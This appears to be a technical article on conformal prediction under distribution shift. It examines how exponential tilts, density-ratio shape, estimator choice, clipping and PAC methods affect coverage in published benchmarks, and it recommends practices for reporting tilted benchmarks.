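The three-point example shows both directions. X is 0, 1 or 2 with source probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an unweighted rule covers 95% of outcomes at x = 0, 90% at x = 1 and 77.5% at x = 2, which averages to 90% over the source distribution.

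| | β = −ln 2 | No tilt | β = ln 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of test points at x = 0 | 71% | 50% | 26% |
| Share at x = 1 | 21% | 30% | 32% |
| Share at x = 2 | 7% | 20% | 42% |
| Retained share of information | 83% | 100% | 74% |
| Coverage of the unweighted rule | 92.7% | 90% | 86.1% |

Both tilts lose information, but only the other tilt lowers coverage, so someone who tested only the tilt with β = −ln 2 might conclude that the unweighted rule maintains its coverage under covariate shift.

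We can also split the covariance into factors. Write c(x) for the rule's coverage at input x. Because w depends only on the inputs, the covariance of w with A is the same as its covariance with c(X), so

change in coverage = correlation of w(X) and c(X) × √χ² × standard deviation of c(X),

with everything on the right computed under the source. For β = ln 2, √χ² is 0.60, the standard deviation of c is 6.6 percentage points and the correlation is very close to −1, which gives the loss of 3.9 points.

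Only √χ² measures the strength of the tilt. If the rule covers 90% of outcomes at every input, the standard deviation of c is zero and no tilt, however strong, changes the rule's coverage. This happens, for example, if the model is accurate everywhere and outcomes scatter around its predictions by the same amount at every input.

### A cheap shift that is expensive to correct

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the unweighted method loses little and weighting loses a lot. The source inputs are uniform over a cube, and the target adds a small share of extra points in one tiny corner.

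Suppose, for example, that the corner contains 1 in 10,000 source points and the extra points make up 5% of the target. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions, is then just under 5%. Coverage is the probability of one such event, so the coverage of a fixed rule can't change by more than 5 percentage points. An unweighted method with 90% coverage on the source therefore has at least 85% on the target.

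The ratio in the corner, however, is about 501, and the retained share is 3.8%. With 376 calibration points, as in the airfoil experiment, about 96% of calibration samples contain no point from the corner. In those samples, weighted conformal prediction gives every test point in the corner an infinite prediction set. In most of the remaining samples, a single corner point outweighs the other 375 combined and largely determines the threshold.

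This example shows why neither measure can replace the other, although its target is not an exponential tilt. The bound on lost coverage is not much use for strong tilts. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by two standard deviations, total variation is 68%, so the bound guarantees only that coverage of 90% doesn't fall below 22%. Correia and Louizos also derive this bound, and point out that total variation is impractical to estimate without the densities.

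### Five datasets with the same effective sample size

Prinster and colleagues tilted five public datasets and adjusted β so that weighting lost about the same amount of information in each. They aimed for an effective sample size of about 50 from 200 training points, which is a retained share of about 25%, or a χ² of about 3.

For the airfoil and red wine data, they tilted the first and last inputs. The other three datasets have 48 to 99 inputs, and for these they tilted one or two principal components, which are weighted sums of the inputs chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. The resulting coefficients ranged in size from 0.0000925 for the wave-energy data to 0.85 for the airfoil data. The airfoil coefficient is about 9,200 times the wave-energy one, although the two tilts are equally strong by this measure. For the superconductivity data, they give the coefficient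 as 0.00062 in their description of the shifts and as 0.6 beside a plot of coverage, perhaps because of a change of units.

JAW is a weighted version of the jackknife+, which fits the model once without each training point and uses the error on the omitted point for calibration. Every point is therefore used for both training and calibration, whereas split conformal prediction divides the data between the two. However, the theorem for JAW guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, or 80% at a 90% target. In the experiments, JAW and weighted split conformal prediction both had average coverage above 90% on all five datasets, with both neural networks and random forests, and their intervals were similar in width.

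The methods differed more in how much their coverage varied from one random split to another. These are the standard deviations over 1,000 repetitions, in percentage points, calculated from the reported variances:

| Dataset | Inputs | Weighted split, neural network | Weighted split, random forest | JAW, neural network | JAW, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
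| Red wine | 11 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Wave energy | 48 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Communities and crime | 99 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

JAW varied less in every case, which Prinster and colleagues attribute to JAW not splitting the data. For the communities and crime dataset with a neural network, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

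The spread also differs between datasets, even though the tilts have the same effective sample size. The weighted split method calibrates on 100 of the 200 points, and after weighting these have an effective sample size of about 25. At 90% coverage, this suggests a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual values range from 4.1 to 6.3.

One possible reason is that the formula for n̂ leaves out how the weights relate to the errors. In the three-point example with β = ln 2, the heavily weighted inputs are also the ones whose coverage is most uncertain. Calculating the variance of the weighted coverage estimate directly shows that n source points give only as much precision as 0.60n target points, instead of the 0.74n that the formula gives. With β = −ln 2, they give as much as almost n target points, instead of 0.83n. Effective sample size is a good first estimate of lost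 precision, but it can be too high or too low.

Prinster and colleagues also varied the strength of the tilt on the airfoil data. As the tilt got stronger, JAW's average coverage stayed roughly constant, but the spread of its coverage grew. They then ran the same control as Tibshirani and colleagues, using the unweighted jackknife+, and again found almost the same distribution of coverage. They conclude, a little more cautiously, that the smaller effective sample size is "largely if not entirely responsible" for the extra spread.

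They also repeated the experiments with weights estimated by logistic regression or a random forest. With both methods, coverage on all five datasets was distributed much as it was with the true weights. The tilt on the 99-input data changed the distribution along only two principal components, and the first components are the directions in which the data vary most. Estimating a ratio that depends on many weakly varying directions could be much harder, so these results don't show that density ratios are generally easy to estimate with 99 inputs.

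### Rare inputs are not always hard inputs

How much coverage an unweighted method loses under a tilt depends on more than the effective sample size. On the superconductivity data, the unweighted jackknife+ lost a lot of coverage with a random forest but very little with a neural network. The data and the tilt were the same, so the weights and the effective sample size were too. Only the model differed, which changed the inputs where the prediction intervals tended to miss.

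Prinster and colleagues tried increasingly strong tilts on the wave-energy data, with 100 repetitions at each, and neither the jackknife+ nor JAW lost coverage at any of them. They conjecture that a tilt lowers coverage when it makes hard-to-predict inputs more common. Tilting makes some rare inputs more common, but rare inputs aren't necessarily hard to predict. They leave a detailed analysis to future work.

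If "hard" means that the method covers the outcome less often, the covariance formula proves the general part of this conjecture. Coverage falls exactly when weight and coverage are negatively correlated. To check whether this also explains the wave-energy result, someone with the data could plot the jackknife+'s coverage on untilted test points against β·x. A flat or rising line would support the explanation.

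Another possible explanation is that the test sets were drawn without replacement, which, as noted earlier, would have made the shifts milder than stated. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same sampling procedure produced a large loss on the superconductivity data.

Tilting favours inputs with a high β·x, rather than rare inputs in general. In a symmetric distribution, inputs with a very low β·x are just as rare as those with a very high β·x, and the tilt makes them rarer still. If a model does badly at only one end, whether the tilt raises or lowers coverage depends on the sign of β.

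If a model does equally badly at both ends, a weak tilt has almost no effect, because the target distribution gains about as many hard inputs at one end as it loses at the other. A stronger tilt eventually lowers coverage, because it moves most of the target distribution to one end. Testing a single value of β can't reveal this pattern.

### Choosing β and reporting it

It helps to choose the direction of β separately from its length. For a fixed direction, the retained share never rises as β gets longer, so a researcher can pick a share and adjust the length until the tilt reaches it. If β·X is Gaussian, its standard deviation must be 0.83 for a share of 50%, 1.18 for 25% and 1.52 for 10%. With a bounded or discrete input, some shares may be impossible to reach. In the three-point example, the share can't fall below 20% for positive β, because even the strongest tilt can only concentrate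 the target on the points at x = 2, which make up 20% of the source.

The direction of the tilt largely determines whether the test is hard for an unweighted method. To make a hard test, a researcher can set aside some of the fitting data, regress the size of the model's errors on the inputs, and use the coefficients as the direction. The reverse direction should give an easy test. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* also designs its regression experiment around changes that can make prediction harder, and includes a setting with no shift as a control.

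Tilting in a direction chosen to make prediction harder is a good way to test whether a correction works when it is needed. The results are a poor guide to how often a correction is needed, because the researcher picked the direction for the damage it does. Random directions are better for estimating that, but they only show what is typical of tilts, not of the changes a deployed model encounters.

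Since β alone says so little, a benchmark should report:

- which inputs or components it tilts, how it scales them, and the standard deviation of β·x in the source, which doesn't depend on the units;
- the retained share for the calibration data and for the pool, and the largest share of the total weight that any single point carries;
- the coverage of the unweighted method before and after the tilt, for each model it tests;
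- the same results for −β, and for at least one weaker and one stronger tilt;
- how the researchers chose β, and whether they tried other values first.

The unweighted coverage is the easiest of these to leave out in a paper about a weighted method. Without it, a reader who sees 90% coverage after weighting can't tell whether the method corrected a serious problem or had nothing to correct, as on the wave-energy data.

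## Whether the shape of the density ratio favours some methods

An exponential tilt always gives a density ratio whose logarithm is linear in the inputs. Real differences between populations can give a ratio of any shape, so a method that handles log-linear ratios unusually well will look better on tilted data than it would on other shifts. This can happen whether the method estimates the ratio or uses one that the researcher supplies.

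### Why logistic regression fits a tilt

Suppose an analyst pools n source inputs with m target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x came from the target are (m/n) · w(x). Under a tilt, w(x) = exp(β·x)/M(β), so

log odds = log(m/n) − log M(β) + β·x.

Logistic regression models the log odds as a + b·x, so it can represent the exponential tilt exactly, with b = β. Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression is "well-specified" for their airfoil tilt. With five inputs, logistic regression learns only six numbers, whereas a random forest has to approximate the same slope with many small steps.

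How well logistic regression matches the density ratio depends on which variables it receives. The airfoil tilt is linear in the log of the frequency, so a logistic regression on the frequency in hertz would have the wrong form. Capping the weights also makes the match slightly worse, because the log ratio is then constant wherever the cap applies.

A change in spread shows how badly logistic regression can fail on another shape. Let a source input be standard normal, and let the target have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. Then

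log w(x) = −0.26 + 0.20x².

Inputs more than two units from the mean make up 4.6% of the source and 12.4% of the target. But the ratio is symmetric, so the best straight line through the log odds is flat, and with enough data logistic regression gives every input the same weight. Weighted conformal prediction then gives the same results as the unweighted method. If the model errs most at the extremes, coverage falls, and more data won't help. Adding x² to the classifier's inputs solves the problem, but an analyst can't learn from a benchmark made only of tilts that it is needed.

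### A poor estimate can still give good coverage

Pournaderi compared logistic regression with a kernel estimate, which estimates each density by averaging Gaussian bumps centred on the sample points. The comparison used the earlier simulation, with five uniform inputs, a coefficient of 2 on the first input and a maximum true density ratio of 4.07.

| Estimator | Inputs from each distribution | Average error in the ratio | Target weight on the wrong inputs | Largest estimated ratio | Largest effect on coverage |
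| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 250 | 0.12 | 5.8% | 6.2 | 0.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.12 | 5.8% | 6.5 | 0.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 0.04 | 2.0% | 4.5 | 0.5 points |
| Kernel | 1,000 | 0.69 | 19% | 36 | 0.3 points |

The error of a correctly specified estimate should roughly halve when the sample grows fourfold. Here it barely changed at first and then fell by almost two thirds, so each row probably reflects chance variation in a single fit. The gap between the two estimators is much too large to be due to such variation.

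Despite its large error, the kernel estimate changed coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points. The general lower bound given earlier, 1 − α minus the average error, would have guaranteed only 21% coverage at a 90% target. To see why the bound was so pessimistic, write S for the size of the prediction error and ŵ for the estimated ratio, rescaled to average 1. At a threshold t, the estimated weights misstate coverage by

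E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) · 1{S ≤ t}] = E_P[ E_P[ŵ(X) − w(X) | S] · 1{S ≤ t} ].

The inner average on the right runs over all inputs whose prediction errors have the same size. Mistakes in the weights cancel in that average unless they are related to the size of the prediction error. Suppose a model is equally accurate for men and women, both sexes are equally common at every age, and the estimated weight at every age is 50% too high for men and 50% too low for women. A quarter of the target weight is then on the wrong people, but coverage doesn't change.

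In Pournaderi's simulation, the noise depends only on the first input. A kernel estimate in five dimensions is rough in every direction, and most of its errors involve the other four inputs, so they largely cancel. Errors don't always cancel this way, and in Hu and Lei's simulation the forest's errors were related closely enough to the score that their test rejected a true null hypothesis every time.

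Under an exponential tilt, logistic regression can reach the intended coverage because it has the right form for the density ratio, while another estimator can reach it because its errors cancel. The researcher knows the true ratio, so they can easily report each estimator's error in the ratio as well as its coverage.

### Recent methods and the ratios they were tested on

Wang and Goel learn the ratio from a user-chosen class of candidate functions and clip every candidate at a level B, replacing w(x) with min(w(x), B). Tibshirani and colleagues instead clip the forest's probabilities after fitting it. Clipping the candidates before the fit makes it possible to prove that the estimate is close to the clipped true ratio, even when the true ratio has no upper limit.

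The proof assumes that the class contains the true ratio. If the class doesn't, the guaranteed coverage drops by a term that depends on how far the best candidate in the class is from the true ratio, and the user can't estimate that term. When the shift is an exponential tilt, a class of exponentials of linear functions contains the true ratio, so the term is zero. A tilted test with that class would not test the effect of this term, which is the only part of the guarantee that a user can't check.

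Wang and Goel's experiment with wildlife photographs doesn't have this weakness. The source and target photographs come from cameras at different locations, so the density ratio is unknown. The candidate class is built on a pretrained image model, and there is no reason to expect it to contain the ratio. With a coverage target of 80%, ordinary split conformal prediction fell well short on average over 30 trials. The clipped method averaged close to 80% and varied least from trial to trial. Likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression, a 2025 method by Joshi and colleagues, also averaged close to 80% on these photographs.

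This is better evidence of robustness to a misspecified ratio than any tilt could give, although it comes from one dataset. The clip level also mattered, since coverage fell significantly below 80% with clips of 40 and 80.

*TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) avoids estimating the ratio. The name stands for "target-induced loss tilting", which is not exponential tilting, and the method aims to improve predictions on the target, not to produce prediction sets. It fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the source outcomes, with a penalty of strength λ on the size of b at target inputs, then discards b and predicts with f. The penalty lets b fit patterns where source inputs are common and target inputs are rare, so that f can fit mainly the patterns that matter on the target.

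Their error bound for neural networks doesn't need a bounded ratio, but it does need the function

p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x)) = 1 / (1 + λw(x))

to be smooth. Under a tilt, this function is a logistic curve in β·x, which is as smooth as the theory could ask for. One of their regression tests is in fact a tilt, between two Gaussians in 4,096 dimensions whose means are up to 3 units apart. At that distance the retained share is exp(−9), or 0.012%, which fits their finding that weighting by the exact ratio deteriorates rapidly as the shift grows.

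Another of their tests uses Beta densities on the interval from 0 to 1. At the largest shift, the source is Beta(5,2) and the target is Beta(2,5), so w(x) = ((1 − x)/x)³. This ratio is not log-linear in x and has no upper limit, but 1/(1 + λw(x)) is still smooth. The only non-smooth case is their point-mass test, whose source puts a large share of its inputs at exactly 0. In that test, prediction error fell at the best theoretically possible rate, although Yamamoto and Wainwright tuned the method using the true function. They also tested on artificially darkened and blurred images, and say the method still needs broader evaluation on natural shifts.

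### Guarantees that hold for most calibration samples

The shape of the density ratio can also change which method performs best when all of them receive the true ratio. An example is Pournaderi's comparison of methods with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over calibration samples. In Pournaderi's experiments, the standard weighted quantile gave less than the intended coverage for about half of the samples. A PAC guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples, where the user chooses the tolerated miss rate α and the failure rate δ. If both are 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples must give at least 95% coverage. Methods achieve this by making the prediction sets wider than usual, and the best method widens them least.

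One option is to take a higher weighted quantile, at level 1 − α + γ instead of 1 − α. Let q be the smallest threshold that covers 1 − α of target outcomes. The chosen threshold gives too little coverage only if it falls below q. If it does, the calibration errors below q carry at least 1 − α + γ of the total weight, even though such errors make up at most 1 − α of the target. An average of independent terms then exceeds its expected value by at least γ, and a standard inequality limits the probability of that. The user picks γ so that this probability is at most δ.

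The other method, which Pournaderi credits to Park and colleagues, applies rejection sampling to the m calibration points. If B is the largest value of the ratio, the method keeps about m/B points, which are an exact sample from the target distribution. The number of kept points with errors above any fixed threshold then follows a binomial distribution, so an exact binomial bound gives the threshold.

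Rejection sampling discards data, whereas the inflated quantile uses every point but relies on a cruder inequality. To compare them, we need the tail average T, which is the average of w over the share α of the target where w is largest. T matters because the prediction sets miss about a share α of the target, and in the worst case those misses fall on exactly the inputs with the largest weights. For large m, the extra coverage that each method aims for is approximately

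inflated quantile: √(2 ln(1/δ) · [α² E_P[w(X)²] + (1 − 2α) αT] / m)

rejection sampling: z √(α(1 − α)B / m),

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For small α, the inflated quantile needs the smaller margin roughly when T is below 0.45B.

T is close to B for the tilt with coefficient 2 on a uniform input. The top 5% of the target all have ratios within 5% of the maximum, because the ratio rises gradually and the tilt moves many inputs towards the high end. In the earlier subgroup example, the subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The top 5% of that target contains the subgroup, with a ratio of 21, and four times as many other people, with a ratio of 0.99, so the tail average is only 5.2.

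Pournaderi ran both shifts with the same outcome model and 20,000 calibration points. The margins in this table come from the formulas above. The widths are relative to that of an ordinary weighted set without a PAC guarantee, and each is the average of the medians from three runs of 150 repetitions.

| α = δ = 0.05, 20,000 calibration points | Smooth tilt | Rare subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio, B | 4.07 | 21 |
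| Tail average, T | 3.97 | 5.2 |
| Margin, inflated quantile | 0.74 points | 0.84 points |
| Margin, rejection sampling | 0.51 points | 1.16 points |
| Extra width, inflated quantile | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Extra width, rejection sampling | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, although only the density ratio differs. If a benchmark contained only the smooth tilt, its results would lead users to choose rejection sampling even when their real problem is a rare group that becomes more common.

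### Clipping and the four tilted datasets

Both routes can use clipped weights, min(w(x), B′), with B′ below B. These weights correspond to a slightly different target distribution, so the method lowers the tolerated miss rate to allow for the difference. In the subgroup example, clipping at 1 removes 1% of the target weight and lowers the tolerated miss rate from 5% to about 4%, but rejection sampling then keeps almost every calibration point instead of one in 21. The user can choose the clip level from the ratio alone, before looking at any outcomes.

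Pournaderi also compared the methods on four public datasets from the UCI repository, this time at a 90% target. These are the extra widths in percent, again relative to a weighted set without a PAC guarantee:

| Dataset | Calibration points | B | T/B | Quantile, unclipped | Rejection, unclipped | Quantile, clipped | Rejection, clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | 3,000 | 57.6 | 0.53 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 41.6 | 35.4 |
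| Abalone | 2,000 | 43.9 | 0.47 | 78.2 | 93.7 | 75.2 | 51.2 |
| Concrete | 500 | 7.1 | 0.89 | 49.6 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 32.6 |
| Power plant | 4,000 | 13.2 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 7.5 |

Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest sets on all four. This agrees with the rule, since T/B is above 0.45 in each case. The rule is rough, though, because without clipping, the inflated quantile gave narrower sets than rejection sampling on three of the four.

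This experiment uses real measurements, but each shift is an exponential tilt that favours high values of one or two inputs. The result is evidence about four such tilts with at most 4,000 calibration points. Pournaderi presents the experiment as a test on "real shifts", and a reader who took that phrase literally could give the result too much weight when choosing a method for a natural shift.

The contrast with rare subgroups also depends on the number of calibration points, as well as the shape of the density ratio. Pournaderi tested three subgroup designs at two values of δ. With 20,000 calibration points, the inflated quantile gave the narrowest sets in all six comparisons, although two of its leads were too small to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 points, clipped rejection sampling gave sets one or two percentage points narrower than the clipped quantile in all six. The UCI calibration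 sets are closer to the smaller size, so sample size may partly explain why their results agree in favouring rejection sampling.

Not all tilts favour rejection sampling either. When Pournaderi tilted a normal input cut off at four standard deviations, B was 33 but T/B was only 0.40, because few target inputs reached the highest ratios. With 20,000 points, the two methods performed almost equally well.

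A third method does well on rare subgroups but is useless on most strong tilts. It calibrates on the source without weights, after subtracting the total variation distance between source and target from the tolerated miss rate. That distance is 1 or 2 percentage points in the subgroup designs, and the method gave the narrowest sets in five of the twelve comparisons with 5,000 or fewer calibration points. For the tilted normal input, the distance is 38 points, far more than the tolerated miss rate of 5%.

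### What a smooth tilt hides

The inflated quantile needs T and the average of w², which are both averages over the source population. In the comparisons so far, Pournaderi used their exact values, but a user would usually have to estimate them. With 20,000 calibration points and another 10,000 source inputs to estimate them, the extra width on the smooth tilt rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%. On the rare subgroup it rose from 4.6% to 11.0%, compared with 7.4% for rejection sampling. Only about five of the 10,000 inputs come from the subgroup, so the estimates have to allow for a lot of uncertainty. Once the source sample had a million inputs, the inflated quantile again had less extra width than rejection sampling.

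Rejection sampling keeps a random subset of the calibration points, so two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets. This variation is small on a smooth tilt. Pournaderi fixed a calibration sample of 5,000 points and repeated the procedure 300 times. On the smooth tilt, coverage ranged from 94.4% to 96.9%. On the rare subgroup it varied more widely, from 93.3% to 98.8%, because the procedure kept only about 240 points each time.

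PAC guarantees are also sensitive to errors in an estimated ratio that don't show up in average coverage. The simplest inflated quantile sets its margin from B, so an estimate that is too large at a single input widens every prediction set. In the estimation experiment, which had a 90% target, the best logistic fit required a margin of 4.5 percentage points. The fits from smaller samples overstated B and required about 5.6 points. The kernel estimate, whose largest ratio was 36, required 19.6 points. This would have put the quantile above 100%, so the only set with a PAC guarantee was the whole line. Logistic regression's advantage on a tilt is therefore much larger for PAC sets than for average coverage.

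### Inputs that appear or disappear

A tilt never adds or removes a kind of input, but real shifts often do. A hospital may close its children's ward, or buy a scanner that produces images unlike any in the source data.

Closing the ward is easy to imitate with a known ratio. If half the source patients are children and the target has none, w is 0 for children and 2 for adults. Weighted conformal prediction then gives the children no weight and behaves like the ordinary method on half the calibration data. This shape is the worst case for the inflated quantile, because the whole target has the largest ratio and so T = B. It is ideal for rejection sampling, which keeps every adult and discards only the children, whose weight is 0. In Pournaderi's simulations of such shifts, rejection sampling came very close to the best result possible with any margin for the quantile.

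If the shift removes everyone below a cutoff on a continuous input, such as everyone under 18, the log odds jump from minus infinity to a constant at that cutoff. A logistic regression on age can only approximate that jump with a steep slope.

The density ratio isn't finite for the new scanner, so no oracle weights exist and the coverage theorem doesn't apply. Researchers can still imitate this case by leaving a group out of the fitting and calibration data and putting it in the test set. They can then check whether the method warns the user or returns very wide sets, instead of confident sets with poor coverage. Yamamoto and Wainwright point out that TILT remains well defined here. But its criterion gives each target error the weight p(x)/(p(x) + λq(x)), which is zero where the source has no data, so the criterion does nothing to keep predictions accurate for the new images.

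### Other shifts with a known ratio

Any positive weight v(x) with a finite source average gives a known density ratio, so the exponent doesn't have to be linear.

| Raw weight v(x) | Effect on the inputs | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exp(γx²) with γ > 0 | More extreme values at both ends | Whether a ratio estimator detects a change in spread |
| exp(γx₁x₂) | A stronger or weaker correlation between two inputs | Whether it detects a change that is hard to see in either input alone |
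| exp(−‖x − c‖²/(2h²)) | Concentration around a chosen point c | Coverage in a narrow population |
| A large constant for one group and 1 for everyone else | A rare group becomes more common | Clipping, infinite prediction sets and PAC methods |
| 1/√x for x between 0 and 1 | More values near zero | Ratios with no upper limit |

The quadratic weight needs some care with unbounded inputs. For a standard normal input, the target exists only if γ is below 1/2, and its variance is 1/(1 − 2γ). The average of w² is finite only if γ is below 1/4, which means the target variance must be below 2. The earlier example with a standard deviation of 1.3 has γ = 0.20 and retains 72% of the information. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the retained share would tend to zero in large samples, although the shift looks only slightly stronger.

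The distance-based weight never exceeds 1, so it avoids this problem and rejection sampling can use it without a cap. Huang and colleagues used a weight of this kind in their second experiment on breast tumours.

Over-representing a group is just as simple on real data. Keeping every member of the group and one in 20 of the other points gives relative weights of exactly 20 and 1. If the group is 1% of a pool of 5,000, about 300 points remain and the group makes up 17% of them. A group that is 0.05% of the pool would have only two or three members, so tests like Pournaderi's require either simulated data or a very large dataset. Logistic regression fits this ratio exactly if group membership is one of its inputs, but not if the group is a region of a continuous input.

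The last weight in the table comes from Wang and Goel, who apply it to a uniform source. The normalised ratio is 1/(2√x), and the average of its square is infinite. The total variation distance is 25 percentage points, so an unweighted method can lose a lot of coverage. But clipping at B removes only 1/(4B) of the target weight, or 2.5% for B = 10. The weight is therefore a good test for methods that clip, but a much harder test for other methods.

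The log of that ratio is −log 2 − ½ log x, so the shift is an exponential tilt in log x. Every known ratio is log-linear in some feature, because log v(x) can itself be the feature. A test therefore favours an estimator that has that feature, and a researcher should include at least one shift whose feature the estimator lacks.

The shape can also come from a natural shift. A researcher could train a flexible classifier, such as boosted decision trees, to tell New York's census records from South Dakota's, then use its odds as v(x) to draw a test set from other New York records. The density ratio is known because the researcher chose it, and its shape reflects the differences the classifier found between the states. The estimator under test should belong to a different model family, because boosted trees would have the same advantage on this ratio that logistic regression has on a tilt.

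## Whether tilting can also represent changes in how outcomes depend on inputs

Every tilt so far has used a weight that depends only on the inputs, so the distribution of Y given X stays the same. If the weight also depends on the outcome, that distribution can change too. The density ratio is still known, because the researcher chooses it.

### The joint tilt

A joint tilt multiplies the source distribution of inputs and outcomes by an exponential factor:

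dQ(x,y) = exp(a·x + b·t(x,y)) dP(x,y) / Z,

where Z is the source average of the exponential. The researcher picks the feature t(x,y), which could be y itself or the product xy. On real data, the researcher draws points from the pool as before, with probabilities now proportional to exp(a·x + b·t(x,y)).

To find the new distribution of Y at a fixed x, divide the joint density by its sum over all outcomes:

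q(y|x) = p(x) p(y|x) exp(a·x + b·t(x,y)) / [p(x) exp(a·x) ∫ p(y'|x) exp(b·t(x,y')) dy']

= p(y|x) exp(b·t(x,y)) / m(x), where m(x) = E_P[exp(b·t(x,Y)) | X = x].

The factor exp(a·x) cancels, as it did for a tilt on the inputs. The other factor stays unless b is zero or t doesn't vary with y. If Y is 0 or 1 and t = y, the tilt multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by exp(b) at every input. If t = xy, it multiplies them by exp(bx), so the change depends on x.

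Label shift is the special case in which the exponent depends on y alone. All points with the same outcome then have the same weight, so tilting leaves the distribution of X given Y unchanged. For example, an epidemic could make flu more common without changing its symptoms. Label shift generally still changes the distribution of Y given X, because a patient with a given cough is more likely to have flu during the epidemic.

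### What correcting only for the inputs leaves out

Suppose x records whether a patient has a fever and y whether the patient is ill. Let exp(a) = 2 and exp(b) = 3, so the raw weights are 1 for healthy patients without a fever, 3 for ill patients without one, 2 for healthy patients with a fever and 6 for ill patients with one. Each cell gives the source share and then the target share:

| | Healthy (y = 0) | Ill (y = 1) | Risk of illness given x |
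| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fever (x = 0) | 45% → 18.75% | 5% → 6.25% | 10% → 25% |
| Fever (x = 1) | 30% → 25% | 20% → 50% | 40% → 67% |

The share of patients with a fever rises from 50% to 75%, so the true input ratio is 0.5 without a fever and 1.5 with one. Weighting the source by this ratio gives an illness rate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%, whereas the true target rate is 56.25%.

The error also affects coverage. Suppose a rule returns "healthy" for patients without a fever and both labels for everyone else. It misses only ill patients without a fever, who make up 5% of the source, so its coverage there is 95%. Under the input weights, coverage would rise to 97.5% on the target, but it falls to 93.75%. The joint ratio gives the correct figure because ill patients without a fever have a weight of 3/2.4 = 1.25, so the rule misses 1.25 × 5% = 6.25% of the target.

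The proof of weighted conformal prediction still holds when the joint density ratio w(x,y) replaces w(x). But the test point's weight then depends on its unknown outcome, so the method has to check each candidate outcome y using the weight w(x,y).

This is a problem for numerical outcomes without known limits. With the weight exp(b·y), every sufficiently extreme y in one direction has a weight greater than a ninth of the total calibration weight. At a 90% target, the prediction set automatically includes every such y. Choi (2026) proves in *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* that the set is then infinite at every input, even if the tilt is known. A benchmark can avoid this by using outcomes with known limits. Tilting on a bounded feature of y, such as its sign, also keeps the weight bounded.

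### Fitting a joint tilt without target outcomes

A user who suspects a conditional shift usually has labelled source data but only inputs from the target. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, proposed a method called ExTRA for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the source to estimate the probability of each label at each input.
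2. For a proposed tilt, use these probabilities to work out the implied target input distribution. In the notation above, its ratio to the source is exp(a·x) m(x) / Z.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the implied distribution is as close as possible to the observed target inputs in Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Use the fitted joint ratio to weight the labelled source data.

In ExTRA, each label has its own intercept and its own coefficients on a set of input features, such as the outputs of a pretrained image network.

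The third step can fail because different joint tilts can produce the same inputs. In the fever example, the target inputs supply a single number, the 75% of patients with a fever. All of these tilts match it:

| exp(a) | exp(b) | Target patients with a fever | Target patients who are ill | Coverage of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 56.25% | 93.75% |
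| 1 | 21 | 75% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The first row is a pure covariate shift and the last is a pure label shift. No number of additional temperatures from target patients would help anyone tell which of the two occurred.

Richer inputs often help, but not always. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs, one centred at −1 and the other at 1, and the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. Nothing may have changed, or the classes may have swapped places, which is a joint tilt with weights exp(2x) for the first class and exp(−2x) for the second. Maity and colleagues give the general form of this example and compare it to clustering, where an algorithm can find the groups but not their labels.

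Maity and colleagues prove that the tilt is unique if every label has an "anchor set", a region of inputs where only that label occurs in the source, and the features vary enough within it. The target inputs in such a region show directly how that label's weight changes. They consider this assumption mild, based on synthetic experiments. It seems reasonable for clear photographs, but much less so for census records, which rarely settle whether someone earns more than $50,000.

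*Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) uses a similar tilt for people whose outcomes are missing. It also states that no method can learn these people's expected loss under a completely general shift, so some assumption is unavoidable.

ExTRA did well on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the hardest test, the target contained only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which make up 5% of the source. The 10% of source images with the largest fitted weights included slightly over 80% of those birds. When Maity and colleagues used the weights to choose among 120 classifiers, their choice had 74% accuracy on this target, compared with 62% when they chose by accuracy on unweighted source data. These tests changed the mix of four known groups, and Maity and colleagues leave more realistic changes in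 Y given X to future work.

### A classification test with a known joint ratio

*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, September 2026) combines ExTRA with weighted conformal prediction. The classification experiment has three classes with Gaussian inputs, and its tilt changes both the class proportions and the distribution of inputs within each class. Limits on the coefficients rule out swapped labels, so the target inputs determine the tilt in principle.

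Choi compared two uses of the fitted ratio. One only weights the calibration errors. The other also tilts the predictor, by multiplying each label's predicted probability by its tilt factor and rescaling the results to sum to one. These are the averages over 30 repetitions at a 90% target:

| Joint ratio | Predictor | Coverage | Labels per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 77.5% | 0.91 |
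| Fitted | Original | 92.4% | 1.45 |
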